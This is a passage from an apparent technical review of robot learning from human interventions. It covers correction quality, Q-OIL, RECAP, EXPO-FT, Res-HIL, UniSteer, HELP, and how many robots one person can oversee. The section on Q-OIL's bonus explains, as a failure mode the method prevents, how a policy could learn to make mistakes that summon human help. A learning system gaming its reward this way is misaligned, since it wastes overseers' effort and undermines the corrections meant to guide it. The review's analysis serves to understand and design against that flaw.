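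The paper also reports that people missed 11.3% of the poor arm's failures and 2.8% of the competent arm's, but these figures conflict with others in the same paper. The poor arm planned to fail in 48 trials. If people had missed 11.3% of those, about five of the roughly 21 uncorrected trials would have been failures. That is about 26%, but the paper reports 4.1%. The figures would agree almost exactly if two labels had been swapped. People would then have missed 7.1% of the competent arm's failures and 4.1% of the poor arm's.

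If people get stricter as a robot improves, a takeover late in training may point to a smaller mistake than an early one. Zhu and colleagues assume the opposite, that people trust a robot more as it improves and wait longer to intervene. Neither study settles this, because the scripted arm never improved and Zhu and colleagues built the growing delay into their experiments.

### Many corrections are no better than the robot's action

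In the *Q-OIL* data, the person's action scored higher than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant, so the lowest rate was barely above chance.

The researchers also measured how much each action delayed success:

cost = steps to the goal after this action / steps to the goal after the best action

On a scale where the best action scores 1 and higher scores are worse, demonstrations averaged 1.91 and interventions 3.16. When the best action would lead to success in 20 steps, those averages correspond to about 38 and 63 steps. In 83% of takeovers, the person made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and in 30% the robot ended up further from success than when the person took over.

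People often had a different solution in mind from the one the robot eventually learned. For example, a person might grasp an object from the left while the robot was learning to grasp it from the right. Both grasps can work, but a robot that copies one while practising the other learns from conflicting examples. By the end of training, the robot's own actions scored at least as high as people's corrections in the same situations.

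These measurements probably understate the quality of people's corrections somewhat. The scores come from a reference policy with its own way of doing the task, and its value estimates may be poor for approaches it rarely tried. Some corrections that scored badly may therefore have been sensible first steps in another plan. Participants also had to steer with a SpaceMouse while watching two camera views, and a person guiding a physical arm by hand might do better.

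Even so, the results are a problem for methods that assume the person's action is always better. Peng and colleagues' mobile robots learned to value every human action at +1 and every overridden action at −1. If a third of those judgments are wrong, other corrections in similar situations have to outweigh the wrong ones.

### Rewarding the correction but not the mistake

Teegavarapu and colleagues concluded that corrections are better used as suggestions about what to try. Their method, Q-OIL, adds a small bonus to the task reward at each corrected step, which makes the robot more likely to explore the suggested action. If the action doesn't lead to success, the task reward should eventually steer the robot away from it.

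Reinforcement learning passes value backwards, so a bonus for corrected steps can also reward the mistake that led to the correction. Suppose a person corrects the robot for 20 steps and each step earns a bonus of 0.025, the amount used in the main experiments. With a discount of 0.99, the bonuses add up to about 0.46 at the start of the takeover. If the policy learns to follow the corrected path, the mistake just before the takeover gains about 0.45, nearly half the value of completing the task, so the robot would learn to make mistakes that bring a person to help.

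Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two value estimates:

target for Q_task = r + γ × Q_task(next step)

target for Q_optimistic = r + bonus + γ × Q_task(next step)

The robot chooses actions using Q_optimistic, but both formulas take the value of the next step from Q_task, which never includes a bonus. The bonus therefore adds 0.025 to each corrected step and nothing to the mistake before it. In a small grid world, a program with a single estimate spread the bonus over every square it had visited and got stuck, while the version with two estimates reached the goal. On simulated arm tasks, success stayed stable with two estimates for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, but fell with a single estimate as the bonus grew.

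The bonus is meant to be temporary. As the robot needs less help, corrected steps make up a smaller share of its data, so the bonus has less influence. In a short training run, this influence may not fade much because the old corrections stay in the data. Q-OIL also copies the corrections, but with a low weight.

### What happened with real people

Four people then supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, for 48 runs. Q-OIL had the highest success rates and needed fewer interventions than the other methods. HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 steps allowed for one task and the 12,000 for the other. This does not necessarily contradict either method's earlier successes, since HIL-SERL's memory-card task took 32,000 steps.

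The tasks on a physical arm were putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 percentage points higher than those of the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. One person supervised all the training.

The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained model on two tasks for a two-armed robot. The comparison method, BC+RL, combined reinforcement learning with copying but gave no bonus.

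| Two-armed task | BC+RL | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket: success | 0% of 30 tests | 50% of 30 tests |
| Same task: share of training steps under human control | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube: success | 30% of 10 tests | 70% of 10 tests |
| Same task: share of training steps under human control | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The backpack result is too large to be explained by chance in the tests, although another training run might have produced a different result. The coffee result, seven successes against three, could easily be due to chance. On the backpack task, the person took over 17 times with Q-OIL and 36 times with BC+RL.

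### When taking over is itself difficult

An operator can take over a robot arm almost at once with a SpaceMouse, but taking over a two-handed humanoid robot is much harder. In *ROVE* (2026), a supervisor paused the robot when it was about to fail. An operator in a motion-capture system then looked through the robot's camera and matched their body and hands to the robot's pose before taking control. Even skilled operators often hesitated, pulled the hands back or took a while to adjust.

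After a takeover, ROVE separates the operator's adjustment period from the recovery that follows. It subtracts 1 point for every step and 500 for a failure. It also subtracts 500 points at the end of the adjustment period, so that the operator's fumbling counts as part of the failure that led to the takeover.

ROVE also estimates the value of a situation optimistically, using a formula that gives more weight to good outcomes. Suppose operators recovered from the same position twice, scoring −40 the first time and −100 the second. An ordinary estimate would be the average, −70. With a weight of 90% on the better outcome and 10% on the worse, ROVE's estimate would be −46. The robot then favours actions with high estimated values instead of copying everything the operator did.

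Over three rounds of training, success at erasing a whiteboard rose from 45% to 80% in 20 tests, and success at putting bread in a toaster rose from 56.7% to 86.7% in 30. HG-DAgger, which copied the operators' hesitation along with their recoveries, did worse on both tasks than a policy trained only on demonstrations. When the researchers moved the penalty to the start of the takeover and kept other settings equal, whiteboard success fell from 65% to 50%. The difference is only three tests out of 20, so it is weak evidence for where to put the penalty.

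Corrections can also be reliable in one part of a task and unreliable in another. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, found that people hanging a decorative knot moved consistently when picking it up but inconsistently when the task required precision. Their program therefore limits how far the policy may stray from the average human action:

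|robot's action − average human action| ≤ κ × spread of human actions

κ is a constant that sets how strict the limit is. If people's actions vary by 1 millimetre in one situation and 5 millimetres in another, the robot has five times as much freedom in the second. On physical arms, this method reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL took. The spread is an imperfect guide to quality, though, because people also vary when several different actions would work equally well.

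### What simulated overseers get wrong

Researchers often test methods with a program in place of the person, because runs with people are slow and expensive. The program's rules for when to step in and what to do can determine which method looks best. In the simulated tests of MILE, the program stepped in according to MILE's own formula, which gave MILE an advantage over the other methods.

Teegavarapu and colleagues ran their six methods with three simulated overseers and compared the resulting rankings with those from four human participants. One overseer stepped in at random, one after single bad actions and one when progress stalled. HIL-SERL did better with the random overseer, and HG-DAgger did better with the one that reacted to bad actions. Only the progress-based overseer produced the same ranking of all six methods as the human participants.

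Two random rankings of six methods would match exactly about once in 720 tries. But the human ranking came from four people on two tasks, and the researchers had tuned the progress-based overseer on data from people doing similar tasks with similar controls. HIL-SERL and RLIF both failed with real people, so their order at the bottom of the ranking may mean little.

When the simulated overseer always succeeded at the task, most methods learned quickly and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest overseers. Testing with a flawless overseer can therefore hide the differences between methods that matter most when people make mistakes.

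Simulated feedback isn't always misleading. In Kharyal and colleagues' study, people often gave different ratings to motions that the task's own reward scored about equally, while the scripted ratings didn't separate them. Yet robots trained on the human ratings performed only slightly differently from those trained on scripted ones. Ratings may be easier to simulate than takeovers of a moving robot, because raters can take their time and don't have to steer anything.

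## Does starting from a pretrained model remove the early failures?

If a robot can do a task moderately well before practice begins, it should need fewer interventions, each should take less effort, and fewer early trials should fail.

Suppose an arm has to plug in a cable and earns a reward only when the plug goes in. If 1% of its attempts succeed, it needs 100 attempts on average to get its first reward, compared with two or three if 40% succeed. An untrained arm also strays in open air, so a person has to steer it through the whole approach. A better-prepared arm reaches the socket by itself but misses by two millimetres, so the person takes over for only a second or two to correct the one part of the task that the arm cannot do.

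If the success rate rises in a straight line during practice, a rough count of the failures is

failures ≈ trials × (starting failure rate + final failure rate) / 2

If an arm reaches perfect performance by the end of 100 trials, it fails about 50 times when it starts with a 0% success rate and about 15 times when it starts at 70%.

### What pretraining provides

Many teams now get this head start from a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Developers usually take a model trained on images and text from the web and train it further on demonstrations from many robots and tasks. The VLA outputs a short sequence of actions at a time. Many produce each sequence by refining random numbers, called noise, into motor commands over several steps.

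Pretraining alone does not make a robot reliable. In *EXPO-FT*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5, a pretrained VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, on 10 to 40 demonstrations of each of eight tasks, such as flipping a toy egg with a spatula and potting a pool ball. The model then succeeded in only 68% of tests on average.

### Practising espresso and laundry

Physical Intelligence's method for reducing such failures is RECAP ("RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies"). In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used it to train a two-armed robot to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes.

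They first pretrained a VLA on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. They also trained a second network, the value function, on the same data to predict how many steps remain until the task is complete. After further training on demonstrations of the target task, the robot made some attempts unaided, while an expert watched others and took over when something went wrong. People labelled each attempt as a success or a failure, and the value function learned to give failed attempts a very low value.

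The program then scored each action by its advantage, which measures whether the robot made faster progress than expected:

advantage = steps remaining now − steps remaining 50 steps later − 50

If the value function predicts 1,000 remaining steps now and 900 after the next 50 steps, the advantage is +50, because the robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps. If the second prediction is 980 instead of 900, the advantage is −30.

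The program generally set a threshold so that about 40% of the practice data counted as positive. It added the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the VLA's input and trained the VLA on all the data, including the mistakes, so that it learned which actions go with each label. When the robot was working, the program always supplied the positive label, which made the better actions more likely. After each round, the team retrained both networks from their pretrained versions to stop errors from building up.

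Human corrections got the positive label whatever their score. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes experts always make good corrections, but Teegavarapu and colleagues' measurements give reason to doubt that assumption.

| Task | Practice attempts | Successes per hour, compared with demonstrations alone |
|---|---|---|
| Double espresso | 414 unaided, 429 with corrections | More than doubled |
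| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 450 unaided, 287 with corrections | More than doubled |
| T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300, all unaided | Up about 50% |
| Cardboard boxes in a factory | Two rounds of 600 unaided and 360 with corrections | About doubled |

The failure rate roughly halved on espresso and varied laundry. The success rate reached about 90% or more on every task except varied laundry, and the robot once made espresso for 13 hours straight. The paper's appendix describes the 600 box attempts as demonstrations, so it is unclear how much the robot practiced that task unaided. Two other ways of using the value function on the T-shirt data produced far fewer successes per hour, so the extra data alone does not explain the improvement on that task.

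The robot still failed many times during training. If the espresso failure rate halved to 10%, it was about 20% beforehand, which would mean roughly 80 failures in the robot's 414 unaided attempts. If the practice attempts lasted 200 seconds, the time limit for success in the tests, the expert would have needed about 24 hours to watch 429 of them. HIL-SERL's operator spent about two hours on the dashboard, but making espresso has more stages, from grinding the beans to serving the cup.

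A strong start can also leave less for corrections to improve. Amin and colleagues point out that taking over disrupts the robot's work and that experts cannot easily correct subtle faults such as slowness. With T-shirts and shorts, the robot worked almost as fast as the experts and useful corrections became hard to give, so the team relied on letting the robot practice unaided.

### Small changes to a trained policy

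Retraining a model with billions of parameters takes a lot of computing. Three 2026 systems do most of their learning in small networks that adjust or steer an existing policy.

In *EXPO-FT*, the VLA proposes eight short action sequences. A small network suggests a slight edit to each, a value network scores all 16 sequences, and the robot carries out the one with the highest score. The VLA also keeps training. When Dong and colleagues froze it, the robot no longer reached a perfect score in the same amount of practice.

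With the full system, the robot succeeded in all 30 tests of every task after an average of 19 minutes of practice. Thirty successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. HG-DAgger, which only copied the corrections, averaged 22 successes out of 30. On the pool shot, it reduced the score from 23 to 14.

The 19 minutes cover only the recorded steps, not resets, which people did by hand on several tasks. The training schedule implies roughly 50 to 250 trials per task. The straight-line estimate then gives 7 to 53 failures per task, minus any the operator prevented.

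Dong and colleagues also tested the robot without the pretrained start and, separately, without human corrections. Each test used one or both of two tasks, picking up a cube and flipping the egg. The robot still succeeded 30 times out of 30 in each case, but it needed more practice. HIL-SERL's memory-card arm, by contrast, never learned without human input.

*Res-HIL* starts from a smaller policy that copies 20 demonstrations and is not a VLA. It never changes that policy and learns only what to add:

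robot's action = original policy's action + learned adjustment

The adjustment starts at zero, so the robot does no worse in its first trial than it would with the original policy alone. When the operator takes over, the program trains the adjustment towards the difference between the operator's action and the original policy's. It also applies small penalties to the robot's last three actions before the takeover, with the largest on the last one.

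On five tasks involving pegs, a vent lid and a cable, average success rose from 45% to 97% after up to 20 minutes of practice on the easiest task and up to 45 on the others. Policies that copied 100 demonstrations without practising averaged 79%. At the reported pace, the 80 extra demonstrations would take about 24 to 48 minutes per task, so an operator could get a higher success rate by spending about the same time on practice instead. On the two peg tasks, the operator also controlled a smaller share of the steps than with HIL-SERL.

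Lu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *UniSteer*, kept a VLA called π0 unchanged after training it on 30 demonstrations per task. A small network learned to choose the noise from which the VLA builds its actions. But a person corrects the robot with an action, not with noise, so the program has to work out which noise would have produced that action. If one refinement step changes x into y, then

y = x + Δt · v(x)

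where v is the change the VLA calculates and Δt is the step size. To go backwards, the program guesses that x equals y, calculates y − Δt · v(x), and uses the result as its next guess. The guesses settle quickly if the steps are small enough. Repeating this for every refinement step takes about a tenth of a second per correction and gives the small network an example to learn from.

Average success on four tasks rose from 20% to 90% after 66 minutes. The same kind of steering reached 55% without human corrections, and copying corrections with DAgger reached 60%. In each round of practice, people performed about one complete trial themselves and took over partway through a few others, compared with eight complete trials for DAgger.

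| System | Starting success | Robot time per task | Human input | Final success | Estimated failures in 100 practice trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EXPO-FT* | 68% | 14–35 min | 10–40 demonstrations, corrections, some resets | 100% | 16 |
| *Res-HIL* | 45% | 20 or 45 min | 20 demonstrations, corrections | 97% | 29 |
| *UniSteer* | 20% | 45–100 min | 30 demonstrations, about one full human trial per round, partial takeovers | 90% | 45 |

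The last column uses the straight-line estimate and ignores rescues. The systems also had different tasks, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. The estimated number of failures depends heavily on the starting point. A VLA that starts at 20% success leaves the operator with almost as many failures as a robot that starts from scratch.

### Adapting without retraining

Other systems try to adapt without changing any network while the robot works. In *VLRLA*, Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave a VLA a memory of its earlier attempts, including the rewards. They trained it on sequences of attempts in which performance gradually improved, so that it learned to continue the improvement. For one real-robot task, they made these sequences by having a person steer progressively more of each attempt, from none of it to the first third, the first two thirds and finally all of it.

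The robot then had to put fruit into a bowl or onto a plate. The original VLA succeeded in 47% of 45 runs. With the memory module, the robot did no better on its first attempts, when the memory was still empty, and succeeded in 42% of them. On its fourth attempts, it succeeded in 62%. That is seven more successes in 45 runs than the original VLA, which could be due to chance, although the success rate rose with each attempt.

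*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a general vision-language model, OpenAI's GPT Astra, instead of a VLA to control a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The model selects from a library of skills, such as walking to a place, picking up an object and opening a drawer, and specifies where to apply each one. It cannot move the joints directly. The robot first explores a kitchen it has never seen, and the model uses the recordings to build a simulated copy of the room. During a task, the model receives the outcome of each skill and can change its plan if one fails.

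The robot gathered coffee bags, threw away spoiled cartons and fetched medicine from a drawer that was out of view when the person asked. It needed no demonstrations or practice in that kitchen, because the team had worked on making the skills reliable earlier, when it built the library. The two demonstrated tasks show that the approach can work in a new home, but they are too few to establish how often it fails.

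### Better at the task, or better at knowing what people want?

Most of these systems learn how to achieve an objective that someone has already set. *EXPO-FT* uses hand-written rules to detect success. In its candy-scooping task, the rule counts candy-coloured pixels and tolerates minor spills, so this training would not teach the robot to avoid them, even if its owner minds.

*HomeBody* takes the objective from the instruction, and the model's general knowledge fills in details such as which cartons count as spoiled. *HumanCLAW* (2026) also uses a single instruction to set the goal, and the program determines how to carry it out. This avoids the long series of queries that other robots need, but only for wishes that people put into words or that the model infers correctly.

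A robot can need many attempts to meet an objective that a person can state in one sentence. Amin and colleagues tested whether RECAP could stop a robot from folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. The robot reached 97% success after two rounds of 600 attempts each. According to the main text, it did so without human corrections, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for this experiment, so the amount of human help is unclear.

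A second VLRLA experiment on a real robot comes closer to testing whether a robot can learn what a person wants. Shi and colleagues told the robot to put a power adapter "into the plate" when there was a green plate and a yellow one. Only the reward revealed which plate was right. Over 44 runs, success rose after the first attempt, once the robot had received some feedback. But the training data included both plates as possible goals, so the robot needed only one bit of information to choose between them, far less than it would need to discover a preference that nobody had listed.

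A pretrained policy can also preserve requirements that the reward leaves out. In *Res-HIL*'s vent task, the robot had to insert one edge of the lid before the other, because pushing the lid straight through could damage it. HIL-SERL inserted the lid in every test but broke this rule in 16% of them, while *Res-HIL* always followed it. It probably helped that *Res-HIL* started from a policy that copied correct demonstrations and favoured small adjustments to it. The same approach would also preserve a demonstrator's bad habits.

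### When the head start disappears

A pretrained policy helps little in situations that its training did not prepare it for. In *UniSteer*, the initial policy failed every test with the object in a position the demonstrations had not covered. Steering without human help still failed at those positions on two of three tasks and succeeded in a quarter of tests on the third. With human corrections, the robot succeeded in every test at those positions, but there were only four per task. A pretrained robot can also fail at precise tasks, as Teegavarapu and colleagues' two-armed robot did on the backpack task when it practised without Q-OIL's bonus.

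Practice can make a pretrained robot much worse. *Res-HIL* also tested a method that learned adjustments without human help. That method's starting policies succeeded in 60–92% of tests on the five tasks, but after practice the robot succeeded in 4% on one task and none on the others. A version that added human takeovers also ended below its starting policy on every task. When *Res-HIL*'s own method did not copy the human corrections, it succeeded in only 20% of tests on the easiest task, compared with 36% before practice. An owner should therefore keep testing the robot against its original policy and be ready to switch back.

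Failures may also become harder to foresee. A pretrained arm can move smoothly towards the wrong place, which gives the operator less warning than an untrained arm flailing near a glass. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, an arm learning without human help repeatedly approached a spoon from above without getting into a position to grasp it. Each approach could look plausible until the last moment.

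A pretrained robot could fail less often than one that starts from scratch and still do more damage, if the operator foresees a smaller share of its failures. Suppose every failure the operator misses breaks something. A robot that starts from scratch and fails in 60 of its first 100 trials would break six things if the operator foresees 90% of the failures. A pretrained robot that fails in only 20 would break eight if the operator foresees 60%. These figures are invented, and none of the teams measured how early an operator could recognise a failing attempt.

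## How many learning robots can one person oversee?

An operator who watches one good robot has little to do. Overseeing ten would cover ten times as much work in the same hour, and if the robots shared a policy, all of them would learn from a correction to one. But several robots may need help at once, and the operator can help only one at a time.

### The classical estimate

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich define *fan-out* as the number of robots one person can operate at once. They estimate it from neglect time (NT) and interaction effort (IE). NT is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person turns away. IE is roughly the time the person then needs to get it going again.

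fan-out = (NT + IE) / IE

A robot that works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention has a fan-out of 10. If it learned to work alone for 18 minutes, fan-out would rise to 19. Cutting the attention it needs to 30 seconds would have the same effect.

Learning should therefore raise fan-out over time. Suppose an untrained robot needs a minute of help after every minute of working alone. Its fan-out is 2, so one person can oversee two of them. If practice increases the time alone to 9 minutes and later to 29, fan-out rises to 10 and then 30. Fan-out may rise more slowly than the robot's skill, because people who distrust a robot step in sooner, which shortens its neglect time. People may also hold a competent robot to a higher standard, as they did with the scripted arm described earlier.

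Resets limit fan-out during training. With the ten-second resets assumed earlier for the dashboard task, one person can serve three robots when trials last 20 seconds, but fan-out falls to 1.9 when the finished policy shortens trials to 8.8 seconds. Olsen and Goodrich describe the reverse case, in which slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time without getting more done. In a factory where the next panel arrives on a conveyor, this limit would disappear.

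Interaction effort includes choosing a robot, understanding what has happened to it, planning a way out and turning the plan into commands. Olsen and Goodrich expect the first two steps to take longer as the number of robots grows, and they suspect that catching up on each robot's situation limits fan-out more than anything else. If catching up adds 30 seconds to the one-minute intervention above, fan-out drops from 10 to 7.

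Timing how long a person uses the controls would miss this mental work. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead measure fan-out and the time robots stay active, then use the equation to calculate interaction effort. If a person keeps four robots going and each works alone for six minutes, the effort is 6 / (4 − 1), or two minutes per interaction, even if the person uses the controls for only 20 seconds.

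The formula also assumes that robots ask for help in turn. Suppose ten robots each work alone for nine minutes on average and need one minute of help, but both times vary randomly, as simple queueing models assume. On average, 1.7 robots are then waiting, even though the person is idle 17% of the time. With five robots, only about 0.25 are waiting, but the person is idle about half the time. An owner therefore has to balance the robots' waiting time against the person's idle time. In a simulation of several operators sharing robots, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found evidence that people may be more effective when they work below their maximum capacity.

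### Choosing which robot to help

*Fleet-DAgger* deals with a fleet of N robots that share one policy and M people who help them, where M is much smaller than N. Each person can help one robot at a time, either by steering it or by resetting it after it gets stuck. The program records all the steering actions in a common dataset and retrains the shared policy on it.

To compare ways of assigning people to robots, the paper defines

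return on human effort = (M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

The formula divides the reward per robot by the helping time per person, except that it includes a 1 to prevent division by zero when nobody helps. In the experiments, the total reward was the number of completed tasks, and human time included only the time people spent helping, measured in hundreds of time steps.

In an invented example, 100 robots complete 5,000 tasks while ten people help for a total of 199 units of time. The return is 0.1 × 5,000 / 200, or 2.5. If a better rule cuts the help to 99 units for the same output, the return doubles to 5. But it also doubles if the owner hires ten more people and the fleet completes the same tasks with the same 199 units of help, which would double the payroll without any gain. The measure works for comparing rules with a fixed crew, but not for deciding how many people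 to hire, and it doesn't count the time people spend waiting for a call.

The paper's own rule ranks the robots at every time step:

1. Robots that are stuck and need a reset come first.
2. Next come robots in situations where the policy is uncertain what to do. For continuous movements, the program measures this by how much several copies of the policy disagree.
3. Last come robots that a learned model expects to get stuck soon.

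When a person is free, the program sends them to the highest-ranked robot that nobody is helping. They must stay for a minimum time so that people don't keep switching between robots. Early in training, the program turns off the first rule and leaves stuck robots where they are, because a robot with a poor policy would soon get stuck again after a reset. People's time is better spent steering other robots and producing training data.

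The main tests had 100 simulated robots, which were two-legged walkers, four-legged walkers or hands turning a cube, and ten supervisors. With all three types, the robots completed more tasks under the new rule than under any alternative, and the return on human effort was up to 8.8 times as high. One alternative chose robots at random, with a threshold set so that it would use about as much human time. It did worse than the new rule, although random requests had done as well as selective ones in the SPARQ experiment described earlier. Some of the new rule's advantage probably came from resetting stuck robots promptly, which the random rule did not do. The hands needed more resets under the new rule than under the alternatives, perhaps because each reset gave them another chance to drop the cube.

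These results depend heavily on the simulation's simplifications. The supervisors were trained programs that always acted consistently, and a reset took five of the 10,000 time steps. In the model, people also know the state of every robot and can switch between robots instantly, which removes the effort that Olsen and Goodrich consider the main limit.

In the paper's physical test, two people worked over the internet with four robot arms to push a cube to a target. The new rule still did best, but only by a small margin. The robots had four possible pushes, and the program measured uncertainty by how evenly a single policy spread its probability over them. The margin may be small because people choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes. A policy trained on their choices then splits its probability between good options, and the program treats this as uncertainty and sends a person to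 a robot that doesn't need one.

### One robot, one watcher

*Robot Learning on the Job* shows how the need for help can fall while a robot is working. Liu and colleagues call their system Sirius. It sorts every recorded step into one of four classes and gives each class a chosen share of the training:

weight of a step = chosen share of its class / actual share of its class

Corrections get half of the total weight. The 15 steps before each takeover get none, because the team's operator took about two seconds to react. Demonstrations keep their actual share of the data, and the robot's other steps get the rest. If the data are 10% demonstrations, 10% corrections, 5% steps just before takeovers and 75% ordinary robot steps, each correction has a weight of 5, each demonstration 1 and each ordinary robot step about 0.53. In simulation, giving corrections more or less than half made the policy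 worse.

A robot that works for months also accumulates more data than it can usefully learn from. Liu and colleagues limited the memory to 500 trials in two simulated tasks that had produced about 1,600 and 3,000 trials. The best method discarded the trials with the fewest interventions first. It performed at least as well as keeping everything and reached a 90% success rate in about half the training time. This kind of selection matters even more for a fleet, which produces data much faster than one robot.

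Besides the falling intervention rate described earlier, the team reported that takeovers became less frequent and shorter on a simulated task of fitting a nut onto a peg. Because these two effects multiply, halving both the frequency and length of takeovers could in principle let one person serve almost four times as many robots.

In practice, each operator still oversaw one robot. Liu and colleagues wanted every task to succeed, so they let the person decide when to step in. That person therefore had to watch all the time, even as the robot came to need less help.

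### Two people and twelve robots

In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a larger arrangement at Shanghai AI Laboratory, where two people divide the work of supervising twelve physical robots.

The Teleoperator sits in one place with a virtual-reality headset, and their only job is to control robots remotely when they run into trouble. Learning to do this well can take weeks or months. To insert a test tube, for example, the operator has to slow down near the hole and lift the arm high enough to keep the bottom of the tube clear of the rack. If the connection drops a few commands, the robot's own policy supplies the missing ones. After a longer interruption, the robot stops.

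The Floor Operator walks among the robots with a small wireless keyboard. When a robot is about to fail, the operator presses a key that stops it and sends its camera feed to the Teleoperator. The Floor Operator also resets the scenes and sets up situations in which the policy has been failing. A model trained on those key presses can also signal that a takeover is needed.

Dividing the work this way means the skilled operator doesn't have to walk and the other person doesn't have to learn to steer. Whetten and colleagues found that specialisation correlated with better performance when several people shared robots, but this doesn't establish that specialisation was the cause.

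The robots started with a pretrained vision-language-action (VLA) model and around 100 demonstrations per task. They went through two rounds of supervised practice and retraining, except on the stirrer task, which needed one round.

| Task | Success before | Success after | Successes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a beaker in a refrigerator | 20% | 80% | 10 → 42 |
| Put a plate in a laboratory reader | 30% | 90% | 13 → 42 |
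| Move four test tubes to another rack | 35% | 95% | 14 → 37 |
| Put a stir bar in a beaker and the beaker on a stirrer | 55% | 90% | 66 → 112 |

Output per hour rose by a factor of 1.7 to 4.2. Hourly output was calculated as the success rate multiplied by the number of trials that would fit into an hour without a break. On the refrigerator task, for example, a trial took 67.2 seconds on average, so about 54 would fit, and an 80% success rate gives about 43 successes per hour. This calculation assumes one robot that never waits for a reset, so it doesn't measure what two people and twelve robots produced in an hour.

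The robots probably had to wait for resets. The finished plate policy takes 78 seconds per trial. By the fan-out formula, one Floor Operator can keep twelve such robots moving only if each reset takes about seven seconds, or less than three for the stirrer task. That leaves no time to watch for failures. Zhai and colleagues did not compare two people with three, or specialists with two people who each do everything, so six robots per person worked but may not be the best ratio.

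### Cutting trials into pieces

Twelve robots also record far more unaided practice than two people can sort through. Much of this practice mixes useful actions with mistakes. A robot may carry a tube to the rack, miss the hole, back off, line the tube up again and then insert it. The trial counts as a success, but a policy that copies all of it also learns to miss the hole before inserting the tube.

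HELP uses a *critic*, a model that judges robot behaviour, to cut such trials into pieces. It watches the video and estimates progress on a scale from −100 to 100, where 0 is the starting state and 100 is completion. From the rises and falls, it separates four kinds of segment:

| Segment | In the test-tube example | Used for training? |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Carrying the tube to the rack | Yes |
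| Idle | Hovering without moving closer | No |
| Causing a failure | Missing the hole | No |
| Recovery | Backing off and lining up again | Yes |

Deleting the miss but keeping the recovery teaches the robot what to do after an error without teaching the error.

On the three tasks that had two rounds, the robots succeeded more often after the first round but took longer, because they had learned many ways to recover from mistakes and still needed them. After the second round, they sped up again. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to better unaided trials, from which the robots learned to act correctly the first time.

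To measure what the critic adds, the team trained two policies from the same starting point with the same number of human recoveries. One also received the segments the critic had kept. The table shows the results of the last round for each task.

| Task | Human recoveries | Success at start of round | Recoveries only | Recoveries and robot segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator | 242 | 45% | 60% | 80% |
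| Plate reader | 134 | 45% | 60% | 90% |
| Test tubes | 300 | 55% | 70% | 95% |
| Stirrer | 230 | 55% | 70% | 90% |

Across all seven comparisons, including the first rounds, the gain in success rate was 1.5 to 3 times as large with the segments, and the gain in hourly output was 1.2 to 3.4 times as large. Every success rate is a multiple of 5%, which would be consistent with 20 tests per policy, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The consistent direction of the results across tasks is stronger evidence than any single row.

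It is less clear that the cutting caused the improvement. The policy trained on recoveries alone received no unaided robot data, and the team did not test a policy that received the same trials uncut, so some of the gain may come from having more data. The critic also scored only 39% on a test of finding setbacks, where 100% would mean ranking every real setback above every other change. The best rival scored 22%.

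The equal budget leaves out the work of building the critic. To train and test it, people labeled about 375,000 points in robot videos with a progress value and written explanations. If each point took only ten seconds, the labeling would take more than 1,000 hours. Other robots and tasks can use the same critic, so the labeling time per skill becomes small for a laboratory that trains hundreds of skills. For someone who wants only four, it would far exceed the time spent on corrections.

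The four tasks took 1,627 human recoveries over all rounds, in addition to 457 initial demonstrations. Two people for twelve robots is low staffing, but it does not mean that each skill needed little human input.

### Sixteen robots, then ninety-six

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy on 16 two-armed robots doing eight jobs. Four robots restocked grocery shelves, and the other twelve made tea, juice and cocktails or packed shoes. The robots sent each finished trial to a central computer, which kept updating the policy and sending it back. An operator could take over at any time, and the policy learned from the steps the operator controlled as well as the robots' own.

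After four hours of live practice, which gave about 60 hours of robot experience, the policy's average score was 0.95. A policy trained only on demonstrations scored 0.76, while HG-DAgger and a version of RECAP both scored 0.85. The method had already reached 0.88 from older recordings, so live practice added 0.07. Most of that gain came from the long drink-making and packing jobs. The paper calls 0.95 a success rate, but a robot could score well on those jobs without completing them cleanly, because evaluators gave credit for each step and half a point for a step that needed a second try.

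Part of the improvement came from how the program estimates values. In data from many robots, similar situations lead to very different outcomes, and a single average hides the rare good ones. Wang and colleagues' program predicts a range of values and picks a point within it, with a more cautious choice when the range is wide. On the long jobs, this raised the score after live practice from 0.78 to 0.91.

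The paper's results show how much a fleet can learn in an afternoon, but its main text does not give the number of operators or how often they took over, so the human time per robot is unknown.

Robots running in parallel can also repeat a failure many times before anyone corrects it. Suppose a new version of the policy breaks something in one trial out of 20, each robot makes 20 trials an hour and the correction takes an hour to reach the fleet. In that hour, 16 robots would break about 16 things, compared with about one for a single robot. An owner can reduce this risk by trying each new version on a few robots first.

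*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) removes human corrections from the later stage of training. People first give demonstrations and corrections until the policy performs reasonably well. After that, they only mark each trial as a success or failure and reset the scene. When a trial fails, the program takes up to three seconds of the recording from shortly before the end and searches other robots' successful trials for similar moments. It then trains the policy more often on what those robots did. A robot that fails to put a phone in its box can learn from another that succeeded from nearly the same position.

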